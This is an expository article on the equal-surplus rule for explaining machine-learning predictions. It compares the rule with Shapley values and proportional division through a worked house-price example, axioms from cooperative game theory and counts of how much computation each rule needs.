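# The Equal-Surplus Rule for Feature Attribution

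## Treating a prediction as a cooperative game

Feature attribution divides a single prediction of a machine-learning model among the inputs that produced it. If a lender's model predicts that an applicant's risk of default is well above average, an attribution shows how much of the excess comes from occupation, how much from income, and so on. The equal-surplus rule is an attribution method that first gives each feature the change in the prediction that comes from revealing that feature alone, then splits the rest of the gap between the prediction and the average prediction equally among all the features. The rule comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how partners might share what they earn together. Condevaux, Harispe and Mussard (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Alternatives to Shapley-based Attribution Methods*, tried it on image and text classifiers.

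People want such a rule mainly because it takes little computation. The formula behind SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the most widely used attribution method, takes twice as much computation with each added feature, while the equal-surplus rule needs only one more measurement. Hiraki, Ishihara and colleagues (2026) examine the rule and several related ones as possible substitutes for SHAP in *A Polynomial-Time Axiomatic Alternative to SHAP for Feature Attribution*.

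For a linear model, the obvious attribution is the coefficient times the feature's value. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that even this implicitly compares the feature's value with zero, and that tree ensembles and neural networks have no single parameter equivalent to the coefficient. To attribute their predictions, one has to change the inputs and record how the output changes.

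### From a model to a game

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number to every coalition, or subset of the players. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. Here v(S) is the profit when the group S is present, and the problem is how much to pay each employee for their contribution to the full staff's profit. In attribution, the features are the players, and v(S) should be the model's output when only the features in S are known.

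A model cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so the missing values must be replaced. Using a fixed value such as zero is simple but arbitrary. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that has gender as one of its inputs. With zero as the replacement, a man's gender gets an attribution of zero if men are coded as 0 but −10 if they are coded as 1, although neither the model nor the man has changed.

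The usual remedy is to average over many stand-ins from a table of background data. To find v(S), one writes the actual values of the features in S into every row of the table, leaves the other columns as they are, runs the model on each row and takes the mean. With t rows,

v(S) = (1/t) × Σ f(x_S, b_r), summing over the rows r = 1, …, t,

where f is the model, x_S stands for the actual values of the features in S, and b_r for the values that row r holds in the remaining columns. Hiraki and colleagues work through a table of four rows and three features. The value v(1), for the coalition that contains only feature 1, takes four runs of the model, each combining the first feature of the case under explanation with the second and third features of one of the rows.

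The baseline, v(∅), is the model's average output over the whole table. No feature needs a stand-in when computing v(N), so v(N) is the prediction itself. The amount to divide is therefore v(N) − v(∅), and an attribution is efficient if its parts add up to exactly that amount.

In textbook games, the empty coalition has value zero. *Advances in Value Theory*, a game-theory paper, lists this condition, v(∅) = 0, among its standard assumptions. It is natural for a firm with no workers, but a house-price model with no known inputs still returns a price. Hiraki, Ishihara and Shino (2024) warned in *Alternative Methods to SHAP Derived from Properties of Kernels* that the assumption need not hold for predictions. Subtracting v(∅) from every coalition value fixes the problem, but anyone who copies a formula from a textbook has to remember to do it.

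A feature can lower a prediction as well as raise it. Write the solo effect of feature i as v(i) − v(∅), the change from revealing it alone. Hiraki and colleagues observe that a single prediction may have both positive and negative solo effects, and that their sum may even have the opposite sign to the total. Some natural ways of sharing the total then fail. In their two-player example, v(∅) = 0, v(1) = 10, v(2) = −9 and v(N) = 15. Sharing the 15 in proportion to the solo effects means multiplying each of them by 15/(10 − 9), so player 1 gets 150 and player 2 gets −135. These shares add up to 15 but are useless as an explanation.

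### Filling in the unknown features

The averaging above replaces the unknown features with values from the table, ignoring the features already known. A one-room flat may therefore keep its own floor area but be given a mansion's five bathrooms. Researchers call this method interventional, though it changes only the model's inputs and nothing in the world, so Chen and colleagues prefer the word "marginal". The conditional alternative draws the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones, so that v(S) becomes the expected output among cases that share the actual values in S. The two definitions coincide when the features are independent, as Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, but features in real data usually are not independent.

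*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) contains a small example that shows how much interventional and conditional filling-in can differ. A model takes two features, each 0 or 1, and returns the first. In the data, the second feature matches the first with probability p. If p is 0.9, both features are 1 in the case being explained, and the baseline is 0.5, then revealing the second feature alone leaves the average output at 0.5 under interventional filling-in, because the model never uses that feature. Under conditional filling-in, revealing it raises the average to 0.9, a solo effect of 0.4, because the second feature is good evidence about the first.

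Chen and colleagues cite a real mortality model that does not use body mass index. Conditional attributions still rate the index as important, because it is correlated with arm circumference and systolic blood pressure, which the model does use. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on the purpose. Someone who suspects that a model relies on a protected characteristic through its correlates may want this behaviour, while someone debugging the model probably wants to know which inputs it uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues, with applications of both kinds, that neither choice is right in general.

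The conditional version is also much harder to estimate. If a person's height is 5.879 feet, the table may have no other row with that height, so the average is taken over a single row. Analysts can accept near matches or fit a second model to supply the missing values, but both introduce errors that are hard to measure. Interventional values can be computed from the table and the model alone.

Hiraki and colleagues use the interventional definition rather than the conditional one throughout their 2026 study of equal-surplus rules. According to Marzouk and colleagues, the popular SHAP algorithms KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP also typically compute interventional values.

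### A house price and its dividends

Suppose a model predicts house prices, in thousands, from location (feature 1), size (feature 2) and door colour (feature 3), and we use interventional coalition values. The model's average prediction is 200. For one house it predicts 227, so the difference to divide among the features is 27.

| Features revealed | Coalition value | Harsanyi dividend |
|---|---|---|
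| none | v(∅) = 200 | – |
| location | v(1) = 210 | 10 |
| size | v(2) = 205 | 5 |
| door colour | v(3) = 200 | 0 |
| location and size | v(12) = 227 | 12 |
| location and door colour | v(13) = 210 | 0 |
| size and door colour | v(23) = 205 | 0 |
| all three | v(123) = 227 | 0 |

Location alone adds 10 and size alone adds 5, but together they add 27. The extra 12 comes from combining them, perhaps because floor space is worth more in a good district. Harsanyi dividends, named after the economist John Harsanyi, formalize this calculation. The dividend of a single feature is its solo effect. The dividend d(T) of a larger set T is v(T) minus the baseline and the dividends of all smaller nonempty sets inside T. For location and size, that is 227 − 200 − 10 − 5 = 12. For all three features, it is 227 − 200 − 10 − 5 − 12 = 0, since the other dividends are zero.

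Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, also give the dividend in one step, as an alternating sum of coalition values:

d(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) × v(S), summing over all subsets S of T, including the empty set,

where |T| is the number of features in T. For the pair this reads 227 − 210 − 205 + 200, again 12. A dividend can be negative, which happens when two features carry much the same information. Had v(12) been 212, the pair's dividend would have been −3. The dividends of all the nonempty sets always add up to v(N) − v(∅), here 10 + 5 + 12 = 27, so the remaining problem is who gets the 12.

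### The Shapley value

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed letting the players arrive one at a time, crediting each with the change in value on arrival, and averaging over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which applies the Shapley value to predictions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace the idea to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko that divided individual predictions in this way.

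Three features can be added in six orders. Location adds 10 in the three orders where it comes before size and 22 in the three where it comes after, so its average is 16. Size adds 5 when it comes before location and 17 when it comes after, so its average is 11. Door colour adds nothing in any order, so its average is 0. These averages are the Shapley values, and they sum to 27.

Many orders share the same set of predecessors, so the general formula groups them:

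φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ i) − v(S) ], summing over all coalitions S without i.

The first bracket is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the marginal contribution of feature i to S. For location, the four sets of predecessors are the empty set, size, door colour, and both. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the marginal contributions are 10, 22, 10 and 22, so the weighted sum is again 16.

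The same value has a shorter expression in dividends:

φ_i = Σ d(T) / |T|, summing over all sets T that contain i.

Each dividend goes in equal parts to the members of its set. Location gets its own 10 and half of the 12, size gets its own 5 and the other half, and door colour gets nothing. Il Idrissi and colleagues place both formulas within wider families. The attributions could still sum to the right total if some orders counted for more than others, or if the members of a set took unequal parts of its dividend, so equal treatment needs a separate justification.

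The standard justification for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the attributions to sum to v(N) − v(∅). Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them. The null-player axiom requires an attribution of zero for a null feature, which is one that doesn't change the value of any coalition when added. Additivity requires that if one game is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution in it is the sum of its attributions in those two.

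Sarpong and Commey outline the proof of uniqueness, which can be illustrated with the house example. With the baseline subtracted, the game is the sum of three simple games: one worth 10 to any coalition that includes location, one worth 5 to any coalition that includes size, and one worth 12 to any coalition that includes both. In the first game, every feature except location is null and gets zero, so efficiency gives location the full 10. Size gets the full 5 in the second game for the same reason. In the third, door colour is null and gets zero, while location and size are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal amounts and efficiency fixes those amounts at 6 each. By additivity, the totals must be 16 for location, 11 for size and 0 for door colour. Any game can be split up in this way, with its dividends as the amounts.

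These axioms constrain how a rule turns coalition values into attributions, but do not specify where the coalition values come from. Chen and colleagues stress that the null-player axiom therefore applies to features that never change a coalition's value, which are not necessarily the features the model ignores. A door colour that the model ignores is always a null feature with interventional values, but might not be with conditional values if red doors were common in expensive streets. The Shapley value could then give door colour credit without violating any axiom.

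### Why exact computation is expensive

A set of n features has 2^n subsets, or coalitions, and the Shapley formula gives the value of each one a nonzero weight. Hiraki and colleagues call every coalition relevant to SHAP, meaning that changing its value alone can change the attributions. Three features need 8 coalition values, ten need 1,024 and twenty need 1,048,576. Nearly every value is an average over the background table, so with 100 background rows, explaining a single prediction from a twenty-feature model takes about 105 million model runs. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features.

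A model's structure sometimes makes Shapley values easier to compute. Marzouk and colleagues prove that interventional Shapley values take only polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and tree ensembles that predict a number, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem. For several kinds of neural network, they prove that the problem is intractable even in the simplest version of SHAP, which uses a single fixed stand-in for each unknown feature. The case for a rule that needs less computation is therefore strongest for neural networks and for models that can only be queried from outside.

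The equal-surplus rule uses n + 2 coalition values: the baseline, the full prediction and one value for each feature alone. For twenty features and 100 background rows, that means 22 values and 2,101 model runs. For the house, the rule uses five of the eight values in the table. It does not use the three values for pairs, including the 227 that shows that the extra 12 comes from location and size.

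## The equal-surplus rule step by step

The equal-surplus rule (ES) starts from the solo effects and then corrects them so that they add up to the right total. As Hiraki and colleagues write it, feature i receives

ES_i = [v(i) − v(∅)] + R/n, where R = v(N) − v(∅) − Σ [v(j) − v(∅)], summing over all n features j.

The first bracket is the solo effect of feature i. The residual R is the gap between the prediction and the baseline minus the sum of the solo effects.

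For the house, the solo effects are 10 for location, 5 for size and 0 for door colour. They sum to 15, but the prediction is 27 above the baseline, so the residual is 12. ES adds a third of the residual, 4, to each solo effect, which gives attributions of 14, 9 and 4. The Shapley values are 16, 11 and 0. They also include the solo effects, but they split the residual between location and size only, whereas ES gives door colour an equal share even though the model ignores it.

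The residual is the sum of the Harsanyi dividends of all sets with two or more features. It can be zero even when features interact strongly. For example, a dividend of 12 for one pair cancels a dividend of −12 for another.

The textbook version of the formula, v(i) + [v(N) − Σ v(j)]/n, leaves out the baseline. With the raw house prices, it gives attributions of about 80.7, 75.7 and 70.7. These add up to the whole predicted price of 227 instead of the 27 to be explained, so each is too high by a third of the baseline. The differences between the attributions are still correct, so the mistake would not show in a chart that only ranks the features.

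### An even split of the gains from cooperation

The rule is decades older than its use on machine-learning models. Driessen and Funaki (1991), in *Coincidence of and collinearity between game theoretic solutions*, called its result the centre of the imputation set, or CIS. Funaki and Driessen (1989) published an earlier version of that work as *Coincidence of and Linearity between Game Theoretic Solutions*. Shan and Kang (2026), in *Three characterizations of the weighted center of imputations value*, point out that many economists now call the rule the equal surplus division value.

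An imputation divides all of v(N) among the players and gives each player at least what that player could earn alone. For the house, with the baseline subtracted, an imputation is three numbers that sum to 27, with at least 10 for location, 5 for size and 0 for door colour. Three imputations give every player the minimum and then add the entire residual to one player's share: (22, 5, 0), (10, 17, 0) and (10, 5, 12). They are the corners of a triangle that contains all the other imputations. The average of these corners is (14, 9, 4), the ES attributions.

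The idea is easiest to see with real bargainers. Driessen and Funaki discuss a water project in the Japanese prefecture of Kanagawa, with cost figures that Suzuki and Nakayama published in 1976. Three cities needed more water, and two farmers' associations had more than they needed. Acting alone, the cities would have spent about 49, 75 and 75 billion yen, and the associations nothing. A joint scheme for all five would have cost 131 billion, a saving of 68 billion. None of the five could save anything alone, so an equal-surplus division gives each of them a fifth of the saving, or 13.6 billion yen. The cities would pay about 35, 61 and 61 billion, and each association would receive 13.6 billion for its water. (Driessen and Funaki themselves used the example to study other rules.)

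According to *Axiomatizations of a Class of Equal Surplus Sharing Solutions for TU-Games* (van den Brink and Funaki, 2009), the usual standard for two players is that each gets their own worth plus half of whatever remains. ES and the Shapley value both meet this standard. If the house model didn't use door colour, both rules would give location 10 + 6 = 16 and size 5 + 6 = 11. The standard can be extended to three or more players in several ways, and ES uses perhaps the simplest, dividing the remainder by the number of players.

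Shan and Kang show that the equal-surplus rule is the only one that meets two requirements. The first is individual rationality: whenever the total is large enough to give all players their solo worth, nobody gets less than that. The second is that if v(N) rises while every other coalition value stays the same, all players gain equally. Shan and Kang prove this for a wider family of rules, extending an earlier result by Calleja and Llerena. The house example illustrates the proof. If the full prediction were 215 instead of 227, with the other values unchanged, there would be exactly 15 to divide. Individual rationality requires at least 10, 5 and 0, so those must be the attributions. Raising the prediction back to 227 adds 12 to the total, so each feature gains 4 and the attributions are again 14, 9 and 4.

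The Shapley value also meets the second requirement, since v(N) enters each feature's Shapley formula once, with weight 1/n. So the two rules must differ on individual rationality, which is the harder requirement to justify for features. A city can refuse to join the scheme if it would pay less by building its own dam, but location can't choose to leave a prediction and doesn't benefit from a high attribution.

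A game may have no imputations. In the variant of the house where location and size overlap, the full prediction is only 212, so the total to divide is 12, but the solo effects still sum to 15. No division of 12 can give location at least 10, size at least 5 and door colour at least 0. *Construction of Compromise Values for Cooperative Games* (2025) defines the CIS value only for games that have at least one imputation, but the formula works for any game. Here the residual is −3, so each feature loses 1, and the attributions are 9 for location, 4 for size and −1 for door colour.

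For a model, whether any imputations exist can depend on an arbitrary choice of output. A lender could predict the probability of default or the probability of repayment, and the two models would carry the same information. Switching between them reverses the sign of every solo effect and of the residual, so the ES attributions also change sign, as they should. But if the residual was positive, it becomes negative, and there are no longer any imputations. The formula therefore applies to predictions better than its original justification does.

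### What the equal share changes

Since every feature receives the same share of the residual, the share cancels out when one attribution is subtracted from another:

ES_i − ES_j = v(i) − v(j).

Location's ES attribution is 5 higher than size's because its solo effect is 5 higher. The second step raises or lowers all the attributions by the same amount, so their order is always that of the solo effects.

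With interventional filling-in, the solo effects are closely related to the partial dependence plot. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) describes this plot as showing how a model's prediction changes as one feature moves across its range, averaged over the observed values of all the others. For location, the height of the plot at the house's district is v(1), which is 210. Subtracting the baseline gives the solo effect of 10, called a centred partial dependence value. A feature's ES attribution is therefore its centred partial dependence value plus a constant that is the same for all features.

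Amri-Jouidel and colleagues credit Shapley values with two advantages over these plots: they account for every combination of features, and they split the outcome into parts that add up. ES has the second advantage but lacks most of the first, because interactions enter it only through a single number, the residual.

Suppose a second house in the same district is small, with a solo effect of −5 for size, and the model predicts 199. The total to explain is −1, the solo effects are 10, −5 and 0, and the residual is −6. Each feature loses 2, so the attributions are 8, −7 and −2. Location's attribution falls from 14 for the first house to 8 for this one, and door colour's falls by the same 6, from 4 to −2. When two houses share a feature value, any difference between the attributions for that feature comes from the residual alone, and it is the same for every feature they share. The drop for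 location therefore does not show how the district affects large and small houses.

The equal share can also change which features look most important. Many charts sort features by the absolute size of their attributions, and adding a constant to positive and negative numbers can rearrange that order. Take a third house, with solo effects of 3 for location, −2 for size and 0 for door colour, and a prediction 5 below the baseline. The solo effects sum to 1, so the residual is −6 and each feature again loses 2:

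| | Location | Size | Door colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo effect | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Equal share of the residual | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| ES attribution | 1 | −4 | −2 |

Ranked by absolute value, location drops from first place to last, behind door colour. Ranked by signed value, the order is still location, door colour, size. The solo effects are therefore enough to show which features push the prediction up relative to the others, but a list of the "top features" may depend heavily on the residual, especially when the residual is large compared with the solo effects.

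### Why the residual is not shared in proportion

An obvious objection is that features with large solo effects ought to get more of the residual. Zou, van den Brink and Funaki (2020), in *Sharing the Surplus and Proportional Values*, set out the alternatives by treating the total as two separate pots. One holds the sum of the solo worths and the other holds the surplus, and a rule can divide either pot equally or in proportion to the solo worths. (Dividing the first pot in proportion just means that everyone keeps their own solo worth.) For the house, the pots contain 15 and 12, and the four combinations give:

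| Rule | Pot of 15 | Pot of 12 | Location | Size | Door colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | equally | equally | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Equal surplus (ES) | in proportion | equally | 14 | 9 | 4 |
| Proportional division | in proportion | in proportion | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| Egalitarian proportional surplus division | equally | in proportion | 13 | 9 | 5 |

Size gets 9 every time because its solo effect happens to equal the average. Proportional division looks rather good on these numbers because it gives door colour nothing, and its attributions for the other two features are no further from the Shapley values than those of ES.

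When solo effects differ in sign, proportional division can rank the features in the opposite order from their solo effects, which Hiraki and colleagues call order reversal. In their example, v(∅) = 0, v(1) = −3, v(2) = 2 and v(12) = 1. The solo effects sum to −1, so proportional division multiplies each of them by 1/(−1) and returns 3 and −2. The feature that lowers the prediction when revealed alone gets a positive attribution, and the feature that raises it gets a negative one. Under ES the residual is 1 − (−1) = 2, so each feature gains 1 and the attributions are −2 and 3, in the same order as the solo effects.

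Proportional division can also produce very large attributions. In the earlier example with solo effects of 10 and −9 and a total of 15, it gave 150 and −135. ES finds a residual of 14, adds 7 to each solo effect and returns 17 and −2. Proportional division is also unstable here. If the second solo effect is −9.9 instead of −9, its attributions jump to 1,500 and −1,485, while those of ES move only to 17.45 and −2.45. At −10 the solo effects sum to zero, so proportional division is undefined, but ES gives 17.5 and −2.5.

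Zou and colleagues avoid such cancellation by considering only games in which the solo worths are all positive or all negative. That restriction may be reasonable for firms or cities, but few predictions from models with many features will meet it. Even the house example doesn't, because door colour has a solo effect of zero. The restriction also doesn't prevent order reversal. With solo effects of 3 and 2 and a total of −5, proportional division returns −3 and −2, so the feature with the higher solo effect gets the lower attribution. Hiraki and colleagues also designed proportional rules that always preserve the order, but found that their attributions still differed from exact SHAP by large and erratic amounts.

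Proportional division would have a less dramatic problem even if every number were positive. Suppose the model adds a flat 15 to its price for any house in this district, whatever its size or door colour. Every coalition value that includes location rises by 15, so the solo effects become 25, 5 and 0 and the total becomes 42. We would expect location's attribution to rise by 15 and the others to stay the same. This happens under ES, where the residual is still 12 and the attributions become 29, 9 and 4. Proportional division gives 35, 7 and 0, so size loses 2 even though the model treats size the same way as before.

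Game theorists call this property of ES covariance. Under van den Brink and Funaki's definition, if every coalition's value is multiplied by a positive number and then a fixed amount is added for each player in the coalition, each player's payoff must be multiplied by the same number and then have that player's amount added. *Characterizations of Proportional Division Value in TU-Games via Fixed-Population Consistency* (2025) says that covariance leads naturally to the CIS value, while requirements about changes to only the full group's worth lead to proportional division. For attribution, covariance seems more useful than those requirements, since models often contain terms that depend on a single feature.

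A geometric argument also supports equal shares. Suppose we trust the solo effects and want to change them as little as possible while making them add up to the required total. If we measure the change by the sum of squared changes, the best correction is the same for every feature. Hiraki and colleagues prove this for a related rule, and the proof also works for ES. At the minimum, moving a little credit from one feature to another can't reduce the sum, which is only possible if both features have been changed by the same amount. For the house, adding 4 to each solo effect gives a sum of squared changes of 4² + 4² + 4² = 48. The Shapley value adds 6, 6 and 0, which gives 72, and proportional division adds 8, 4 and 0, which gives 80.

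The strength of this argument depends on the reason for measuring corrections by squared changes. If we summed the absolute changes instead, all three corrections would total 12, and the measure would not favor any of them. The argument also assumes that a good attribution should stay close to the solo effects. Someone who cares about interactions might well reject that, since the Shapley value's larger correction assigns the 12 to the features whose interaction produces it.

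### Counting coalition values and model runs

Ease of computation was already a reason to study these rules before anyone applied them to machine learning. Dragan, Driessen and Funaki (1996), in *Collinearity between the Shapley value and the egalitarian division rules*, observed that all algorithms for the Shapley value took on the order of n × 2^n steps. They compared the Shapley value with the CIS value and two similar rules partly because those three were easier to compute.

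Of the n + 2 coalition values that ES needs, the full prediction takes one run of the model, while the baseline and the n one-feature values each take one run per background row. With m rows, the number of runs is

(n + 1) × m + 1.

With 30 features and 100 background rows, ES takes 31 × 100 + 1 = 3,101 runs. The exact Shapley formula needs 2^30 coalition values, about 1.07 billion, and roughly 107 billion runs. The number of ES runs grows in proportion to m, the number of background rows, so it is usually practical to use a larger background table, which makes the averages more reliable.

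These are the costs of explaining one prediction from scratch. Explaining many predictions with the same model and background table is cheaper still, because most of the work can be reused. The baseline is the same for every row. The value v(i) depends on the row only through the value of feature i, so all houses in the same district share the same v(1), whatever their size and door colour. An analyst can compute the average once for each district and look it up afterwards. (This also works with conditional filling-in, although the stored averages are then no longer partial dependence values.)

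Suppose the data contain 20 districts, 50 sizes and 8 door colours. With 100 background rows, the 78 one-feature averages and the baseline take 7,900 runs. After that, each new house needs only its own prediction, which the analyst will normally have already. Explaining 10,000 houses takes 17,900 runs, compared with about 4 million if each explanation starts from scratch. The Shapley value allows much less reuse, because the average for a pair of features depends on the values of both. With 30 features that take 10 values each, there are 300 one-feature averages but 43,500 averages for pairs, and far more for larger coalitions.

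For features such as exact floor area, which may have a different value in almost every row, one can compute the averages at a grid of points and interpolate between them, as in a partial dependence plot. Interpolation introduces some error, but the attributions still add up to the correct total because the residual absorbs any error in the solo effects. Suppose interpolation puts the average for the house's size at 207 instead of 205. The solo effects become 10, 7 and 0, the residual shrinks to 10, and the second step of the rule gives attributions of about 13.3, 10.3 and 3.3. All three are wrong, but they still add up to exactly 27. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the stored averages are accurate, and checking them requires recomputing some of them directly.

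## Which axioms the rule keeps, and why irrelevant features get credit

Only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry, additivity and the null-player axiom together, and it depends on all 2^n coalition values. Any rule that uses fewer values must therefore violate at least one of the four. The equal-surplus rule violates the null-player axiom, so door colour gets 4 in the house example even though the model doesn't use it.

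Other rules that take little computation fail different axioms. Using the solo effects (10, 5 and 0) as the attributions fails only efficiency, since they add up to 15 instead of 27. Proportional division gives null features zero but is not additive. Another rule reveals the features in a fixed order and credits each with the change when it is revealed. With location first and size second, this gives 10, 17 and 0. It takes only n + 1 coalition values and fails only symmetry, because the attributions depend on the order. If size comes first, they become 22, 5 and 0.

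### Efficiency, symmetry and linearity

ES is efficient by construction, since the residual is exactly what the solo effects leave unexplained.

The ES rule satisfies symmetry. Symmetric features make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither of them, including the empty one, so they have equal solo effects and therefore equal ES attributions. The rule also gives equal attributions to any two features with equal solo effects, even if they interact differently with the other features, which symmetry does not require.

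Linearity is additivity plus a condition on scaling. If one model's output is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions must be the same weighted sum of theirs. This matters whenever people combine models. Suppose a second model also has an average prediction of 200, gives the house solo effects of 2, 7 and 0, and predicts 218. Under linearity, we get the same attributions whether we average the two models and explain the result or explain each model and average the explanations.

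| | Solo effects | Total to explain | ES | Proportional division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10, 5, 0 | 27 | 14, 9, 4 | 18, 9, 0 |
| Second model | 2, 7, 0 | 18 | 5, 10, 3 | 4, 14, 0 |
| Average of the two explanations | – | – | 9.5, 9.5, 3.5 | 11, 11.5, 0 |
| Explanation of the averaged model | 6, 6, 0 | 22.5 | 9.5, 9.5, 3.5 | 11.25, 11.25, 0 |

Under ES, the two routes give the same attributions. Every coalition value of the averaged model is the average of the two models' values, and the ES formula only adds them, subtracts them and divides by n, which is the same for both models. Proportional division divides by the sum of the solo effects, which differs between the models, so its two routes rank size and location differently. A random forest that predicts a number averages the outputs of many trees, so an analyst can compute ES attributions for each tree and average the results.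 This doesn't work for an ensemble that takes a majority vote, because a vote is not an average of outputs.

### What a null feature receives

A null feature has a solo effect of zero, so its ES attribution is R/n. That is zero only when the residual is zero. In terms of Harsanyi dividends, the rule is

ES_i = d(i) + (1/n) × Σ d(T), summing over all sets T with two or more features.

The Shapley value divides d(T) among the members of T, while ES divides it among all n features. Van den Brink and Funaki show this with games in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains a certain group of players and 0 otherwise. If the group has at least two members, ES gives every player 1/n, whether or not that player is in the group.

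How much credit irrelevant features get depends on how many there are. If the house data had k null features instead of one, each would get 12/(k + 2). With ten of them, each gets 1, which leaves 11 for location and 6 for size. With 98, each gets only 0.12, but together they get 11.76 of the 12 that location and size produce jointly. In a model with many features, the credit to any one irrelevant feature may be too small to notice, even though irrelevant features together get most of the credit for interactions.

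Deleting an irrelevant column also changes the other attributions. Without door colour, location rises from 14 to 16 and size from 9 to 11. ES satisfies what Van den Brink and Funaki call the weak null player out property, which requires that removing a null player change everyone else's payoff by the same amount. The differences between the remaining attributions therefore stay the same. The Shapley value satisfies a stronger version, in which the other payoffs don't change at all.

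### The family of efficient, symmetric and linear rules

ES and the Shapley value belong to one family, whose members differ only in a short list of coefficients. Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, give the general formula. With the baseline subtracted from every coalition value, so that v(∅) = 0, every efficient, symmetric and linear rule has the form

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ b_(|S|+1) × v(S ∪ i) − b_|S| × v(S) ], summing over all coalitions S without i,

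where b_0 = 0, b_n = 1, and the coefficients from b_1 to b_(n−1) can be any numbers. Setting them all to 1 gives the Shapley value. ES has b_1 = n − 1 and sets all the others below b_n to zero.

To check this for three or more features, we need only the coalitions S whose terms are not zero:

- The empty coalition has weight 1/n and contributes (n − 1)/n × v(i).
- Each coalition of one other feature j has weight 1/[n(n − 1)] and contributes −v(j)/n.
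- The coalition of all features except i has weight 1/n and contributes v(N)/n.

These add up to the ES formula, v(i) + [v(N) − Σ v(j)]/n, where the sum runs over all features j. With two features, b_1 = n − 1 = 1, so ES and the Shapley value have the same coefficients.

Grouping the terms by coalition size makes the coefficients easier to interpret:

φ_i = v(N)/n + (1/n) × Σ b_s × D_i(s), summing over sizes s = 1, …, n − 1.

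Here D_i(s) is the average value of the coalitions of size s that contain feature i, minus the average value of those that don't. Every feature starts with an equal share of the total, and b_s determines how much each comparison moves it. For the house, the equal share is 9 and the comparisons are:

| | Location | Size | Door colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| D(1), coalitions of one feature | 7.5 | 0 | −7.5 |
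| D(2), coalitions of two features | 13.5 | 6 | −19.5 |

The Shapley value adds a third of each comparison, so door colour gets 9 − 2.5 − 6.5 = 0. ES doubles the weight on the one-feature comparison and ignores the two-feature comparison, which contains most of the evidence that door colour deserves no credit. Door colour therefore gets 9 − 5 = 4.

Two other members of the family give door colour even more credit. Equal division sets every coefficient below b_n to zero. The solidarity value, which Nowak and Radzik proposed in 1994, replaces each player's marginal contribution to a coalition with the average marginal contribution of all its members.

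| Rule | b_1 | b_2 | Location | Size | Door colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Solidarity value | 1/2 | 1/3 | 11.75 | 9.67 | 5.58 |
| Equal surplus (ES) | 2 | 0 | 14 | 9 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 16 | 11 | 0 |

It also follows from the general formula that only the Shapley value always gives null features zero. If feature i is null, then v(S ∪ i) = v(S), and the second bracket becomes (b_(|S|+1) − b_|S|) × v(S). For the sum to be zero whatever the other coalition values are, the coefficients b_1 to b_n must all be equal, and since b_n is 1, they must all be 1, which gives the Shapley value.

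### Null, nullifying and dummifying players

Game theorists have also asked which axiom could replace the null-player axiom and lead to ES instead. Casajus and Huettner (2013), in *Null, nullifying, or dummifying players*, found one that makes for a neat comparison. Each of the three rules below is the only one that satisfies efficiency, additivity, symmetry and an axiom about one special type of player. (The definitions again assume that the empty coalition is worth zero.)

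| Type of player | Worth of any coalition that contains the player | Required payoff | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | The same as without the player | Zero | Shapley value |
| Nullifying | Zero | Zero | Equal division |
| Dummifying | The sum of its members' solo worths | The player's solo worth | Equal surplus |

A nullifying player stops all production, while a dummifying player stops only cooperation, so everyone still produces what they can alone. Van den Brink (2007), in *Null or Nullifying Players*, proved the result for equal division and also characterized ES using an invariance axiom. Casajus and Huettner thought the ES characterization obscured what is distinctive about the rule.

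ES meets the dummifying-player axiom. If a game has a dummifying player, the full set N contains it, so N is worth the sum of the solo worths. The residual is then zero, and each player gets its solo worth.

The house shows why no other rule will do. With the baseline subtracted, its game is the sum of three simple games:

1. Each coalition is worth the sum of its members' solo effects. Every feature is dummifying here, so the attributions are 10, 5 and 0.
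2. The coalition of exactly location and size is worth 12, and every other coalition is worth zero. Adding door colour destroys the 12, so door colour is dummifying and gets its solo worth of zero. Location and size are symmetric and the full set is worth zero, so they get zero too.
3. The full set is worth 12, and every other coalition is worth zero. All three features are symmetric, so each gets 4.

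Additivity requires the attributions to be 14, 9 and 4. In the earlier proof for the Shapley value, adding door colour did not change the 12, so door colour was a null feature and its attribution was zero.

Casajus and Huettner also characterize ES without additivity. A coalition's surplus is its worth minus the sum of its members' solo worths. They require that if every coalition containing a player has at least as large a surplus in one game as in another, the player also receives at least as much beyond their solo worth in the first game. ES is the only efficient and symmetric rule that meets this requirement.

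Van den Brink and Funaki derive ES differently, from a requirement they call consistency. Suppose one player leaves with their payoff, and the others divide the rest, each worth the same alone as before. In this smaller game, the rule must give the remaining players the same payoffs as in the original. If location leaves with 14, size and door colour have 13 to divide and solo worths of 5 and 0. The residual is 8, so they get 9 and 4 again. The Shapley value fails this test. If location leaves with its Shapley payoff of 16, the Shapley value splits the remaining 11 into 8 for size and 3 for door colour, instead of 11 and 0.

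ES is the only efficient rule that is consistent in this sense and follows the usual standard for two players, under which each gets their solo worth plus half the remainder. When players are removed until only two are left, the standard makes the difference between their payoffs equal to the difference between their solo worths. This holds for every pair, and efficiency fixes the sum of all payoffs, so together they determine each player's payoff.

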